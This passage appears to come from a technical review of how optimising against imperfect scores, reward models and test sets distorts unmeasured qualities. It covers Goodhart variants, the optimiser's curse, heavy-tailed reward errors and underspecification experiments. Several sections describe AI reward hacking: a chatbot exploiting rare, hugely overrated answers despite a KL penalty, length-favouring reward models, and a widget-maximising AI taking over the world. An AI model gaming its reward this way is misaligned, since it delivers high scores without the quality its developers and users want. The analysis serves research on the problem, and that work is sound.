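Accuracy has an index above 1 but gets less than half the effort it should, because pleasing the user takes so much of the budget. The dividing line in this example is about 1.6, and it moves whenever another quality's weight changes. When qualities differ in importance, a higher index also doesn't always mean more effort. A quality with w = 10 and r = 10 has an index of 1 but gets far more effort than one with w = 1 and r = 2, which has an index of 1.5.

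The paper's main proposition does hold. Unmeasured qualities have the lowest index, and each gets less effort under the score than it would under the designer's own weights, provided it gets some effort under both.

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem gets worse as AI agents gain more tools. They count one quality for each tool and one for each pair of tools that interact. If all pairs interact, 10 tools give 55 qualities and 100 tools give 5,050. A testing budget that grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools will cover a shrinking share of these qualities. But this doesn't prove that the harm grows, since many of the unmeasured pairs may hardly matter. They also treat an evaluator that returns a single number as covering only one quality. But that number can be a weighted sum of all the qualities, and if the weights match the designer's, every index is 1 and there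 is no distortion.

Wang and Huang propose experiments but leave them to future work. One would give the same model more tools and measure whether its unevaluated qualities get worse. Nadaf (2026) presents *reward-lens*, a software library that computes a version of the index for reward models, the learned evaluators that developers use to train chatbots. Its method is simpler than the formula above. It estimates how well a set of test questions covers each quality and treats poor coverage as distortion. Nadaf tried the library on two reward models, with about 695 pairs of answers for each. The listed experiments examine how the reward models arrive at their scores, and none trains a chatbot to test whether poorly covered qualities get worse.

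To calculate the index, Wang and Huang propose obtaining the weights r_i from the gradients of the reward model, that is, from how its output responds to small changes. Nadaf compared a similar linear calculation of how much each part of the network contributes to the score with the effect of swapping that part's activity between two answers. The rank correlation was −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other. These figures are about parts of a network, not qualities such as accuracy, but they are a reason to check calculated weights by experiment.

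### When a quality is free, or useful

The proof of Theorem 1 depends on every attribute using some of the budget. If an attribute uses none, lowering it frees no budget for the others, and it drifts like the lean of the strut. If it uses very little, the best-scoring design still has it at its floor, but a search may take a long time to get there, just as the small penalty on the two pumps evened out their flows only slowly. Such an attribute can therefore seem to drift freely in short runs, with the distortion becoming visible only in long ones.

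Some unrewarded qualities help the rewarded ones, at least up to a point. The machinist on piece pay will still do some maintenance, because a jammed machine makes no parts. Let x be her output of parts and y the condition of the machine, and suppose her daily limit is x² + y² − xy ≤ 75. As long as y is less than half of x, better maintenance lets her make more parts. If only x counts, her best choice is x = 10 and y = 5, for a total of 15. If both count equally, the best choice is about 8.7 each, for a total of about 17.3. Piece pay therefore leaves the machine in worse condition than the employer would like, but well above the floor. Wang and Huang likewise expect such links between qualities to reduce the distortion without removing it.

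For a real design, the engineer needs to know how much of the unrewarded quality the rewarded qualities require. The bracket, for instance, needs some resistance to buckling just to be assembled, but if the simulation never tests for buckling, the score doesn't favor designs with even that much.

### Scores with a target

Another assumption of the model is that more of a rewarded attribute always raises the score. But once a program passes every test in a pass/fail suite, giving up readable error messages can't raise its score, though the changes that got it to pass may already have removed them.

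*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a reply to Russell's remark, makes a similar point using the example of a widget factory. An AI system that maximises the number of widgets has a reason to take over the world's widget industry, and then the world. If its target is exactly 15 widgets, an efficient but ordinary production method is enough, and other variables needn't go to extremes.

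The post then shows that a target does not remove the problem if production varies by chance. With a penalty of (v − 15)² for making v widgets, the average penalty is the variance of v plus the squared distance between its average and 15. An ordinary method can bring the squared distance to zero, but the variance can nearly always be a little smaller. In the pump example, where the target is one litre per second, a storage tank steadies a fluctuating flow and a larger tank steadies it more, so a score with no term for space favours the largest tank that will fit.

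### Scores that read every quality

Adding the missing attributes to the score does not guarantee a good result, because the score can still weigh them wrongly. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study scores that rise with every attribute the user cares about in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They report that Neth criticised the earlier model for considering only scores that leave attributes out.

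Their result concerns the Pareto frontier, the set of designs in which no attribute can improve without another getting worse. If the attributes are bounded, then for any design on the frontier there is some score that rises with every attribute and has its maximum there. Maximizing the worst such score produces the design on the frontier that the user likes least. In their example, an AI system runs a restaurant, and one score that rises with both the number of meals and customer satisfaction is highest when satisfaction is zero.

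For the website with four attributes, the worst design on the frontier is (10, 0, 0, 0), with a total of 10. Maximizing revenue plus 0.01 times the sum of the squares of the other three attributes produces this design. That score increases with all four attributes, but its result is worse for the user than that of the score that ignores diversity and well-being completely, which gives a total of 14.1.

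This shows that very bad scores exist, but not that designers are likely to choose them. Cross and colleagues make the same point and say that estimating the risk would require a probability for each possible score. The harm also depends on the shape of the frontier. If the user likes every design on it about equally, even a badly weighted score does little harm.

### How much a score has to specify

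In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a score must contain to be safe under strong optimisation. They call a result catastrophic if its value is below a threshold V†, which lies between the values of two baselines. The first is behaviour chosen with no knowledge of the environment or the true goal, such as that of a robot with an untrained controller, which falls over and does little harm. The second is skilful pursuit of an arbitrary goal, which they expect to turn out much worse.

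Let v be the average value of pursuing an arbitrary goal, plus half a standard deviation. Let p be the greatest chance that a capable system could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over possible environments. To avoid catastrophe, the score must contain at least

(1/p) × [V† log₂(V†/v) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − v))]

bits of information about the true goal. The factor 1/p is there because a score that identifies one good outcome is no use if that outcome turns out to be impossible. It has to identify enough alternatives.

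If V† is 0.5 and v is 0.01, the part in square brackets is about 2.3 bits. With p at one in a million, the score needs at least 2.3 million bits, which is under 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers for an AI agent that maintains a company's software. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the agent might need millions or billions of alternatives. Their conclusion that safe scores are impractical depends on these rough guesses as much as on the theorem.

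The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent. Under that assumption, an engineer who learned that a bracket with a 4.0-millimetre wall is safe would learn nothing about one with a 4.1-millimetre wall. A second theorem allows groups of similar outcomes to share a value. Marklund and colleagues argue that the required information would still be large, because if one outcome in a group is unreachable, the similar ones probably are too.

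They also prove that a poor score can be useful if the optimisation is weak enough. However few bits are available, optimising some score that fits within them, at the right strength, beats the uninformed baseline, provided some uninformed choices really are better than others. The website shows how hard it can be to find that strength. The best place to stop is (5, 5, 5, 5), where the score is 10 out of a possible 14.1 and still rising, so the score can't be used to tell when to stop.

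## Theory: unrewarded qualities that move with the score or with its errors

The search removes the zinc coating because its weight can be used for the struts instead. A feature that uses no weight can also change in the same direction in every run if high-scoring candidates tend to have more of it. Plant and animal breeders have an equation for this.

### Traits that come along with the selected one

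Suppose a farmer breeds only from the hens that lay the most eggs. The selected hens lay 20 more eggs a year than the flock average, but their daughters inherit only part of that advantage. If the heritability is 0.3, the daughters lay about 6 more than the old average. Rogers (2023), in *Response to Natural Selection on a Quantitative Character*, sets out this rule and the version for several traits at once, which Russell Lande introduced in 1979:

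Δz = Gβ.

Here Δz lists the change in each trait's average over one generation. β lists how steeply reproductive success rises with each trait when the other traits stay the same. G is a table with each trait's genetic variance on the diagonal and the genetic covariances between traits elsewhere.

Take two traits with variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, and a selection strength of 0.4 on the first trait only. Then

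Δz₁ = (1 × 0.4) + (0.5 × 0) = 0.4

Δz₂ = (0.5 × 0.4) + (1 × 0) = 0.2.

The second trait changes half as much as the first, even though nobody selects for it. To keep the second trait constant, the breeder has to select against it with a strength of 0.2, which reduces the change in the first trait from 0.4 to 0.3 per generation.

In an evolutionary design search, G corresponds to the covariance between features among new designs, to the extent that later designs inherit those features. This covariance depends largely on the encoding and the mutation operator. Suppose the bracket's arm has a slot for a cable tie, and the operator usually enlarges the arm and the slot together. The slot's width hardly affects stiffness, but selecting for stiffness will still widen the slot in each run until it is too wide for the tie.

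For gradient descent, the exact counterpart of G is JJᵀ, where J is a table of how much each feature changes per unit change in each of the program's internal numbers. A small step of size η changes the features by ηJJᵀβ, where β is how steeply the score rises with each feature. In the two-pump example, storing the second flow in units of two litres puts 1 and 4 on the diagonal of JJᵀ, which is why the second flow grew four times as fast as the first. Off-diagonal entries appear when one internal number affects two features.

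Like the strut that leans left in most encodings, the slot comes out the wrong width in run after run, even though the right width would barely reduce stiffness.

Biologists have to estimate G from relatives, and the estimates can be poor. *The role of selection and evolution in changing parturition date* estimated the genetic covariance between birth date and birth weight in red deer at −1.78, with a 95 per cent interval from −4.38 to 0.56, so even its sign was uncertain. An engineer can generate 1,000 mutants of a design and measure the correlation between two features to within a few hundredths, but the result applies only near that design. The equation also depends on an assumption about the population. *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations* (Houchmandzadeh, 2013) points out that the single-trait version relies strongly on a normal distribution of the parents' genotypes.

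### The optimiser's curse

A score's error also moves with the score. Suppose each design's score is its true value plus an independent error, and that true values and errors are normally distributed with equal variance. Then, on average, half of a high-scoring design's lead over the average score is due to error.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that someone who always picks the project with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is right on average. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The winner's score is at least as high as that of the truly best candidate, and its true value is no higher. The evaluator therefore overrates the winner by at least as much as it overrates the truly best candidate. The average error for the truly best candidate is zero, because the scores played no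 part in deciding which candidate that is.

If all candidates are equally good and have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the overrating in units of σ depends only on the number of candidates. Smith and Winkler give 0.56σ for the best of two and 1.54σ for the best of ten. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives about 2.5σ for 100 candidates, 3.2σ for 1,000 and 4.9σ for a million. If the errors in a stiffness simulation have a standard deviation of 2 per cent, the best of 1,000 equally stiff brackets will seem about 6.5 per cent stiffer than it is.

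In this case the engineer has still chosen a bracket as good as any available. The harm comes from believing the figure, for instance when deciding whether the bracket meets a requirement.

The overrating is smaller when candidates really differ. Smith and Winkler considered three candidates whose true values are one σ apart. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raised the overrating in this case from 0.22σ to 0.54σ after a simulation error had made the original figure too low. The best candidate is chosen 73 per cent of the time. With a separation of 3σ, it is chosen 98 per cent of the time and the overrating is 0.07σ. A successful search tends to make the problem worse because its last steps compare designs that are nearly equal.

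Errors that all candidates share do not affect which design is chosen. If the simulation assumes steel that is 5 per cent too stiff, every steel bracket's score rises by the same proportion and the ranking stays the same. The curse comes from errors that differ between designs, and a deterministic simulator can have those too. Rerunning it on the winning design repeats the same error, whereas a bending test on the finished bracket gives an independent measurement.

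In *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, Akhbari (2026) calls the effect an "overfitting tax" on AI systems that search for research results. In an evolutionary search, the total number of candidates scored is what matters, so spreading the same total over more generations does not necessarily help.

Random errors make the winner look too good in every run, but they don't favour any particular feature. The winning bracket may have two struts in one run and three in the next. If the evaluator scores some kinds of design less reliably than others, selection consistently favours those kinds. *The best cause will disappoint you*, a blog post by titotal, explains this effect using estimates of how many lives different charities save. Suppose a search scores 100 conventional brackets with an error of σ and 100 unusual ones with an error of 3σ, and all 200 are equally good.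 The best conventional score is about 2.5σ above the true value and the best unusual score is about 7.5σ above it, so an unusual bracket nearly always wins.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each score with what the engineer expected beforehand. If true values vary with a standard deviation of 1 around an average of zero, a score with error variance s² should be multiplied by 1/(1 + s²). A conventional bracket that scores 2 with an error variance of 1 then has an expected value of 1. An unusual one that scores 5 with an error variance of 9 has an expected value of 0.5, so the conventional bracket is the better choice. When every score has the same error variance, this shrinking corrects the top design's score but doesn't change the ranking. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply these distributions, and for a new kind of design there may be little to base them on.

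### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law is often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it. In the *regressional* one, selecting for a high score selects for error as well as true value. This happens with any inexact measure, but in the paper's simplest model, where the error is normally distributed, the selected designs are still better than average.

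*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when the search reaches designs unlike those used to check the measure. A simplified formula that is accurate for ordinary designs may be wrong for extreme ones. Suppose the true value of a bracket is x − 0.1x³, where x is one of its features, and an engineer who has only seen brackets with x between 0 and 1 uses x as the score. Within that range the score is never wrong by more than 0.1. True value peaks at about 1.2, when x is about 1.8, and then falls. A search that maximizes the score and can go as far as x = 4 would choose x = 4, where the score is 4 and the true value is −2.4.

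A measure can also fail abruptly. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind is faster than it can handle. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional and extremal Goodhart to interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation gets stronger.

Extremal errors push searches in a consistent direction. In the example above, every sufficiently strong search ends at the largest x available. Similarly, some stiffness simulations overrate checkerboard patterns of solid and empty cells, so searches that use them tend to produce checkerboards.

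*Causal* Goodhart arises when a feature and the true value are correlated only because something else affects both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a reward model that learns to give long answers higher scores because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting answers by that score can then make them longer without improving them. *Adversarial* Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals, and a program that searches for bracket designs has no such goals. The people who supposedly bred cobras in colonial India to collect a reward for dead ones are an example of such an agent.

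### When rare errors are very large

The average true value of designs selected for very high scores depends on how common very large errors are. If true value and error are independent and normally distributed, raising the required score keeps raising the average true value of the designs that pass. It may not do so if errors are usually small but occasionally huge.

For example, suppose true values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator scores designs exactly, except for one in 1,000, chosen regardless of quality, where a fault adds 10 to the score. Designs that score at least 1 have an average true value of 1.5. Raising the threshold to 2 increases that average to 2.3, but it falls to 1.9 at a threshold of 3, 0.1 at 4, and almost zero at 5. Hardly any designs have a true value of 5 or more, so nearly all the designs that pass the highest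 threshold do so because of the fault, and these are no better on average than designs picked at random.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve falls. Suppose the error is independent of true value, meets a condition slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed, and has a sufficiently heavier tail than true value does. Then, as the threshold rises without limit, the average true value approaches what it was with no selection. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential, as a normal distribution's is, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit as the threshold rises.

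In the example with the fault, the average true value recovers as the threshold nears and passes 10, reaching about 0.8 at 10 and 1.5 at 11. The fault never adds more than 10, so at these thresholds even a design that exploits it needs a good true value to pass. Heavy-tailed errors have no such maximum.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a stronger conclusion for errors that follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's. Among the top scorers, a higher score goes with a *lower* true value. The faulty evaluator produces the same pattern. Among designs scoring at least 2, the correctly scored designs mostly score between 2 and 3, while those that exploit its fault score around 10 and have an average true value of zero.

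Developers who train chatbots on a reward model often try to limit the damage by keeping the chatbot close to where it started. They do this with a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of the chatbot's answers have changed. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty doesn't guarantee protection when the error is heavy-tailed. A chatbot could give an answer with an enormous undeserved score so rarely that the penalty stays near zero, yet often enough to raise its average score by any amount. Kwa and colleagues prove only that such a solution exists, and they think training with the usual penalty would more likely reach a different one.

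They also tested two small reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random sequences of text fragments with each model, and 16,000 texts written by a chatbot with the larger one. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for the larger model on random text. Samples of this size would probably miss an error that affects one text in a million, so they also searched for high-scoring text, and found only modest scores. This is some evidence against heavy tails in those two models, but little evidence about other evaluators. For example, a score that divides stiffness by weight can become very large if an error brings the calculated weight close to zero.

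Kwa and colleagues also warn that real errors are probably not independent of true value, although their results on thresholds require independence. In engineering, the designs a simulator gets most wrong may also be unusually bad, and strong selection would then do worse than choosing at random.

### Safety margins

Suppose the best score goes to the lightest strut that can carry 1,000 newtons, and each square millimetre of cross-section can carry 100 newtons. The search returns a strut of exactly 10 square millimetres, since any more would add weight. Most optimised designs sit at a limit like this unless something else stops the search first, such as steel bar being available only in standard sizes.

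A margin is an unrewarded quality that adds weight, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem predicts its loss. The margin can fall no lower than zero, where the design only just meets the requirement. The harm from losing a margin appears more suddenly than the harm from losing the zinc coating. If real loads vary evenly around 1,000 newtons, half of them exceed what the strut can carry, however small the variation. If a design is made to only just meet ten such limits, which vary independently, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of meeting them all. Ben-Haim measures robustness as the gap between estimated and required performance, divided by a scale of uncertainty. The strut has no such gap, so its robustness is zero.

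The optimiser's curse adds to this. When the evaluator's strength estimates contain errors, the lightest strut that seems to pass is often one whose strength the evaluator overestimates, so the strut may fail even under the intended load.

Reliability-based design optimisation accounts for the variation by replacing the requirement "must carry the load" with "must carry the load with a probability of at least 99.9 per cent". If loads follow a normal distribution around 1,000 newtons with a standard deviation of 50, the lightest acceptable strut has a cross-section of about 11.5 square millimetres. Using 15 per cent more steel reduces the failure rate from one half to 1 in 1,000.

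The new strut is exactly at the new limit, so its reliability depends on the assumed variation being right. If the true standard deviation is 100 newtons, the failure rate is about 6 per cent, roughly 60 times the rate the engineer planned for.

Carlson and Doyle show in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* what this dependence does to a design with many parts. Their model is a forest on a 32 × 32 grid. A spark lands somewhere, and the fire burns every tree connected to the one it hits. The yield is the average share of the grid that still has trees afterwards. In a random forest, yield rises with planting density until the trees form one large connected cluster, then collapses.

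A designed forest does much better. Carlson and Doyle's program plants trees one at a time, always at the site that gives the highest expected yield, using a fixed map of where sparks are likely. Its yields exceed 0.9. The firebreaks enclose small groups of trees where sparks are common and large groups where they are rare.

The design is efficient because it relies on details of the map. One tree planted by mistake in a firebreak lets fire spread into the next group, while in a random forest a small change makes little difference. If sparks start landing evenly over the whole forest, large fires become more common than small ones, because a large group is a bigger target. Carlson and Doyle note that engineers commonly accept a yield below the peak to reduce this sensitivity. They also stress that the model does not represent any real forest or machine.

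The model suggests checking designs from an automated search for weaknesses against hazards that the evaluator treats as rare or leaves out. The search removes protection against these hazards in every run that uses the same evaluator.

### What each route predicts

Several of the routes in the theory sections make repeated runs agree on a feature, and in some of them the feature does nothing for the score. Forcing a feature to its correct setting lowers the best attainable score if the feature competes for a budget or exploits an error in the score, but not if the feature came from the starting point, the encoding or a correlation. The table omits the distortion index, which does not reliably give the direction for qualities that the score measures.

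| Route | Condition | Predicted direction | Should repeated runs agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | No step of the search changes the feature | Stays at its starting value | Only if they start from the same value |
| Regulariser | A small penalty breaks the tie | Towards the value with the lowest penalty | Yes, if the runs are long enough |
| Encoding or mutation bias | Some values have more encodings, or mutations produce them more often | Towards the common values, which are often simple | Usually, if the bias is strong |
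| Shared budget | The feature uses something that rewarded qualities need | Towards its floor | Yes, once the search is near the best score |
| Unrewarded but useful quality | Rewarded qualities need some of it | Down to the amount they need | Yes |
| Wrong weights | The score measures the quality but misjudges its importance | Usually towards overvalued qualities | Yes |
| Correlated response | The feature varies together with a rewarded one among new candidates | The sign of the covariance | Yes, with the same encoding and similar starting designs |
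| Random error | Errors differ between designs but not by type | The score is too high; no feature is favoured | On the overrating, but not on the design |
| Unequal uncertainty | The evaluator scores some types of design less reliably | Towards the least reliable scores | Yes |
| Error linked to a feature | The evaluator overrates designs with the feature | Towards the feature | Yes, once the search can reach such designs |
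| Heavy-tailed error | Rare, huge errors are independent of true value | True value returns to the average | On the lack of benefit, but not on the design |
| Lost safety margin | Margin costs something and earns nothing | Towards zero margin | Yes |

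## Experiments: trained models with equal test scores

Neural networks are convenient for checking these predictions because a team can train the same model many times, changing one arbitrary choice each time, and compare the results. D'Amour and colleagues, 40 researchers mostly at Google, did this with models of images, text, genes and medical records. They scored each model on an ordinary test set, a random sample set aside from the same source as the training data.

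The researchers first retrain a model several times, changing only something that should not matter, usually the random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. They confirm that the retrained models do about equally well on the ordinary test, then run stress tests on all of them. They check how much the stress test results vary, whether the ordinary score predicts this variation, and whether the models differ systematically or only by luck on a few test items. If the stress test results closely followed the ordinary score, the models would not really have been tied, because the score could have been used to pick out the better ones.

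Training with new seeds reaches only a small part of the near-optimal set. It can show that a behaviour varies within the set, but a behaviour that stays the same across seeds may still vary elsewhere in it. In the 2022 journal version, D'Amour and colleagues define the pipeline as the full procedure for training and validating a model. A team that adds a stress test to its validation has changed the pipeline, and the new test may distinguish models that previously scored the same.

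### An epidemic, a random network and 1,000 genetic scores

Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, people go from susceptible to infected to recovered, and the number infected, I, changes at the rate

dI/dt = βI(S/N) − I/D.

Here S is the number of people still susceptible, N is the population, β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. At first nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early data determine this difference but not β and D separately.

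Suppose the growth rate is 0.1 per day. An illness that lasts two days with β = 0.6 fits the data, and so does one that lasts 20 days with β = 0.15. In a city of a million people, the first epidemic peaks with about 15,000 people infected at once and the second with about 300,000.

D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent and got widely different forecasts by changing only the starting value of D. They had generated the data from the same equations, so the model had exactly the right form. Later data would distinguish between the forecasts, because growth slows as fewer people remain susceptible, but by then a forecast is less useful. Epidemiologists instead use outside evidence, such as measurements of the virus in patients.

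The second example is a network with one hidden layer, in which the first set of weights is random and training adjusts only the second set. When the network and the dataset are both very large, networks with different random weights have the same error on unshifted inputs, but their predictions differ nearly as much as that error allows. A small shift in the inputs can triple the error of one network while barely affecting the others. D'Amour and colleagues calculate this shift from the weights of the network whose error they want to increase, so the result proves that such shifts exist but not that they are common.

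The third example uses real data. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait, in this case pressure inside the eye, by adding up the effects of many genetic variants. Many variants are so highly correlated that analysts group them into clusters and use one from each. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores from UK Biobank data that used different representatives of the clusters. All 1,000 did about equally well on British participants left out of training. Their performance varied far more on participants classed as "non-British", and the rank correlation between performance in the two groups was only 0.135. Using the representatives chosen by a popular software tool gave slightly better predictions than using random ones in the British group, but no better predictions in the non-British group.

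### Fifty image classifiers

D'Amour and colleagues also trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, changing only the seed. They did the same with 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, but these all started from one model already trained on another image collection. The stress tests were distorted versions of the ImageNet test photographs and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

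| Test | 50 ResNet-50 networks | 30 BiT networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet test | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 networks varies more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If the accuracies are normally distributed, the best and worst of the 50 networks differ by about 11 percentage points on pixelated images. Accuracy on ordinary images is little help in finding the best network, because its correlation with accuracy on the distorted images was weak and every confidence interval included zero.

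The variation on ObjectNet was much smaller. To check whether it was due to chance, D'Amour and colleagues calculated how much accuracy would vary if errors fell at random among the networks. The variation on ObjectNet was larger than chance would explain (p = 0.002), while the variation on the ordinary test was not (p = 0.20). On average, two ResNet-50 networks disagreed on 16 per cent of the ordinary images and 51 per cent of the ObjectNet ones.

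But all 50 networks share most of the loss. Pixelation lowers the average ResNet-50 network's score by 56 points, and picking the best of the 50 would recover only about a tenth of that. D'Amour and colleagues emphasise the variation between networks because it distinguishes underspecification from other kinds of failure, but the shared loss matters more to someone using the network.

### Kidneys and pronouns

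One of the medical models estimates the risk that a hospital patient will develop acute kidney injury within 48 hours. It uses the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which include the times of blood tests. Most patients have a routine test in the morning, and patients who need closer monitoring may have extra tests at other hours. The time of a test is therefore a clue to the risk, but it also depends on hospital routines, which can change.

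D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions, using five seeds for each of three types of network. On the ordinary test, all 15 scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a measure that reflects both missed cases and false alarms. They then shifted the time of day in the records. In a second test, they also removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance became worse and more varied, especially with both changes. Two versions that differed only in their seeds each changed many of their decisions, but mostly for different patients or at different times.

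In a preliminary experiment, a version trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test. By the forcing check from the first section, this means the networks did not need to use the time of day to get their score.

In the language example, D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT, an older language model, from scratch five times on general text. They then trained each copy further, in 20 separate runs, to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The 100 resulting models were between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent accurate.

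The stress test used sentences about people with various occupations, in which the context shows who the pronoun refers to. The researchers measured how much the pronoun's gender affected each model's answers, then correlated this effect with the share of women in each occupation. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the models. Earlier work had found a range of about the same width, 0.31 to 0.55, across different types of model. Accuracy on the main task hardly predicted how much a model relied on gender (rank correlation 0.08).

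Models built from the same first-stage copy tended to rely on gender to a similar extent. A team that downloads one public copy of BERT and repeats only the second stage could therefore see much the same bias every time. It might blame the task or its own data for a bias that depended on the seed used to train the downloaded copy.

### What a rerun can show

If the score rewards an unwanted behaviour, models trained the same way should all learn it. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have based that judgement on information missing from the photograph, so a model may need to use the ink to get the best possible score. If several behaviours score equally well, models trained the same way should differ in which one they learn.

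Repeating a training run can help show where a defect comes from. A defect that varies between runs with the same setup and equal scores suggests free drift, while one that appears in every run suggests a cause in the objective or the data. The second inference is weaker, because the BERT models could share a bias from starting at the same point, and the kidney networks tended to use the time of day even though a network without it scored as well.

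The number of runs also limits the test. Even if all ten runs have a defect, up to about a quarter of future runs could lack it, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A defect can also be partly shared across runs and partly vary between them, as with the pixelated images. The shared part need not be caused by the score, because pixelation removes detail that any network would find useful.

Reruns do not measure how many different models could have reached the same test score. Teney and colleagues estimate their "degree of underspecification", introduced in the first section, by counting the differing models they can train. They train these models together and penalize any two that respond to the same small changes in an image. This penalty alone would allow models that differ only in how they respond to changes that hardly occur in real photographs, such as changes to isolated pixels,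 so a second penalty discourages responses to such changes. For answering questions about pictures, they trained three models that gave the same answers to most questions but relied on different parts of the picture. The count shows that such models exist, but not how often ordinary training would produce each one.

### Accuracy on the line

The main objection is that a model's ordinary accuracy usually predicts its accuracy on other kinds of data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks. They plotted each model's ordinary accuracy against its accuracy on shifted data, such as newly collected photographs or satellite images from later years. Many of the plots were almost straight lines once the scale was stretched near 0 and 100 per cent.

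The line explained 99.6 per cent of the variation for a new version of the ImageNet test and 98.4 per cent for the satellite images. Changing the amount of training data, the length of training or the model's settings moved models along the line but not off it. The models generally lost accuracy on shifted data, but those that did best on the ordinary test still did best.

Ordinary accuracy can predict shifted accuracy across the models Miller and colleagues compared, whose scores ranged widely, even if it fails to separate reruns of one model. Suppose ordinary accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points across many models, and shifted accuracy rises point for point with it, apart from independent variation with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. A line fitted to these models explains 99.8 per cent of the variation in shifted accuracy. Among reruns whose ordinary accuracy has a standard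 deviation of only 0.1 points, the correlation is just 0.2. D'Amour and colleagues found a correlation of 0.22 for ResNet-50 on ObjectNet, although with 50 networks they could not rule out zero. A successful design search also ends with designs whose scores are nearly equal, so the line is little help in choosing among them.

Miller and colleagues offer a theory of when to expect a line. In their simple setting, the shift moves the data in a random direction. With many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to whatever a given model relies on, so the shift affects all models in much the same way. The line can fail to hold if someone chooses the direction with knowledge of the models. D'Amour and colleagues did this with their random networks, so the two results are compatible.

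Some of Miller and colleagues' own tests did not show a clear linear relationship between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on changed data. When they added a simple kind of random noise to images, a line explained only 44 per cent of the variation. In Camelyon17, a task of detecting tumours in tissue images from several hospitals, models with 95 per cent ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50 per cent (no better than guessing) to 95 per cent on images from a new hospital. Averaging each model over ten runs left a similar spread, so the choice of random seed cannot explain all of it.

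### When a higher score means worse performance

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten Camelyon17 networks that differed in their original seeds. They retrained the last layer of each, using ten new seeds and between one and ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. In nearly all of the ten groups, longer training went with slightly higher ordinary accuracy but lower accuracy at the new hospital. When they pooled the groups and kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes, ordinary accuracy was similar across classifiers but accuracy at the new hospital varied widely.

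Free drift would produce a vertical line, while a falling line suggests directional distortion, because better scores go with worse results. Teney and colleagues call this misspecification. On Camelyon17, ordinary accuracy varied little, and the decline was clearest in models they had deliberately trained to rely on different features. Ordinary training might seldom produce such models, but the researchers also found inverse correlations, to varying extents, in four of five other datasets without this method. In two of these, stopping training at the point of best ordinary accuracy meant giving up accuracy on shifted data.

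Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noisy data combined with irrelevant input features can also be enough to produce an inverse correlation.

The benchmarks may also hide the problem. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) worked out when a shift reveals that a model relies on misleading features. Under those conditions, the strong correlation between models' accuracy on the original data and on the shifted data disappears. Most of the leading benchmarks they audited still showed this correlation, which suggests that those benchmarks are poor tests of such reliance. But their audit didn't measure how often harmful shifts happen in practice. If the correlation holds under most of the shifts that users meet, ordinary accuracy is still a good guide for them.

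An average can also hide losses on some images. If a model with a better ordinary score gains 6 points on 60 per cent of the shifted images and loses 4 points on the rest, its overall accuracy on them still rises by 2 points. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard benchmarks for groups of images on which higher ordinary accuracy predicts lower accuracy. Some of these groups contained more than half of the shifted test set. Searching many possible groups could turn up some by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation here because the groups are this large and their images have related content.

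### Language models trained again

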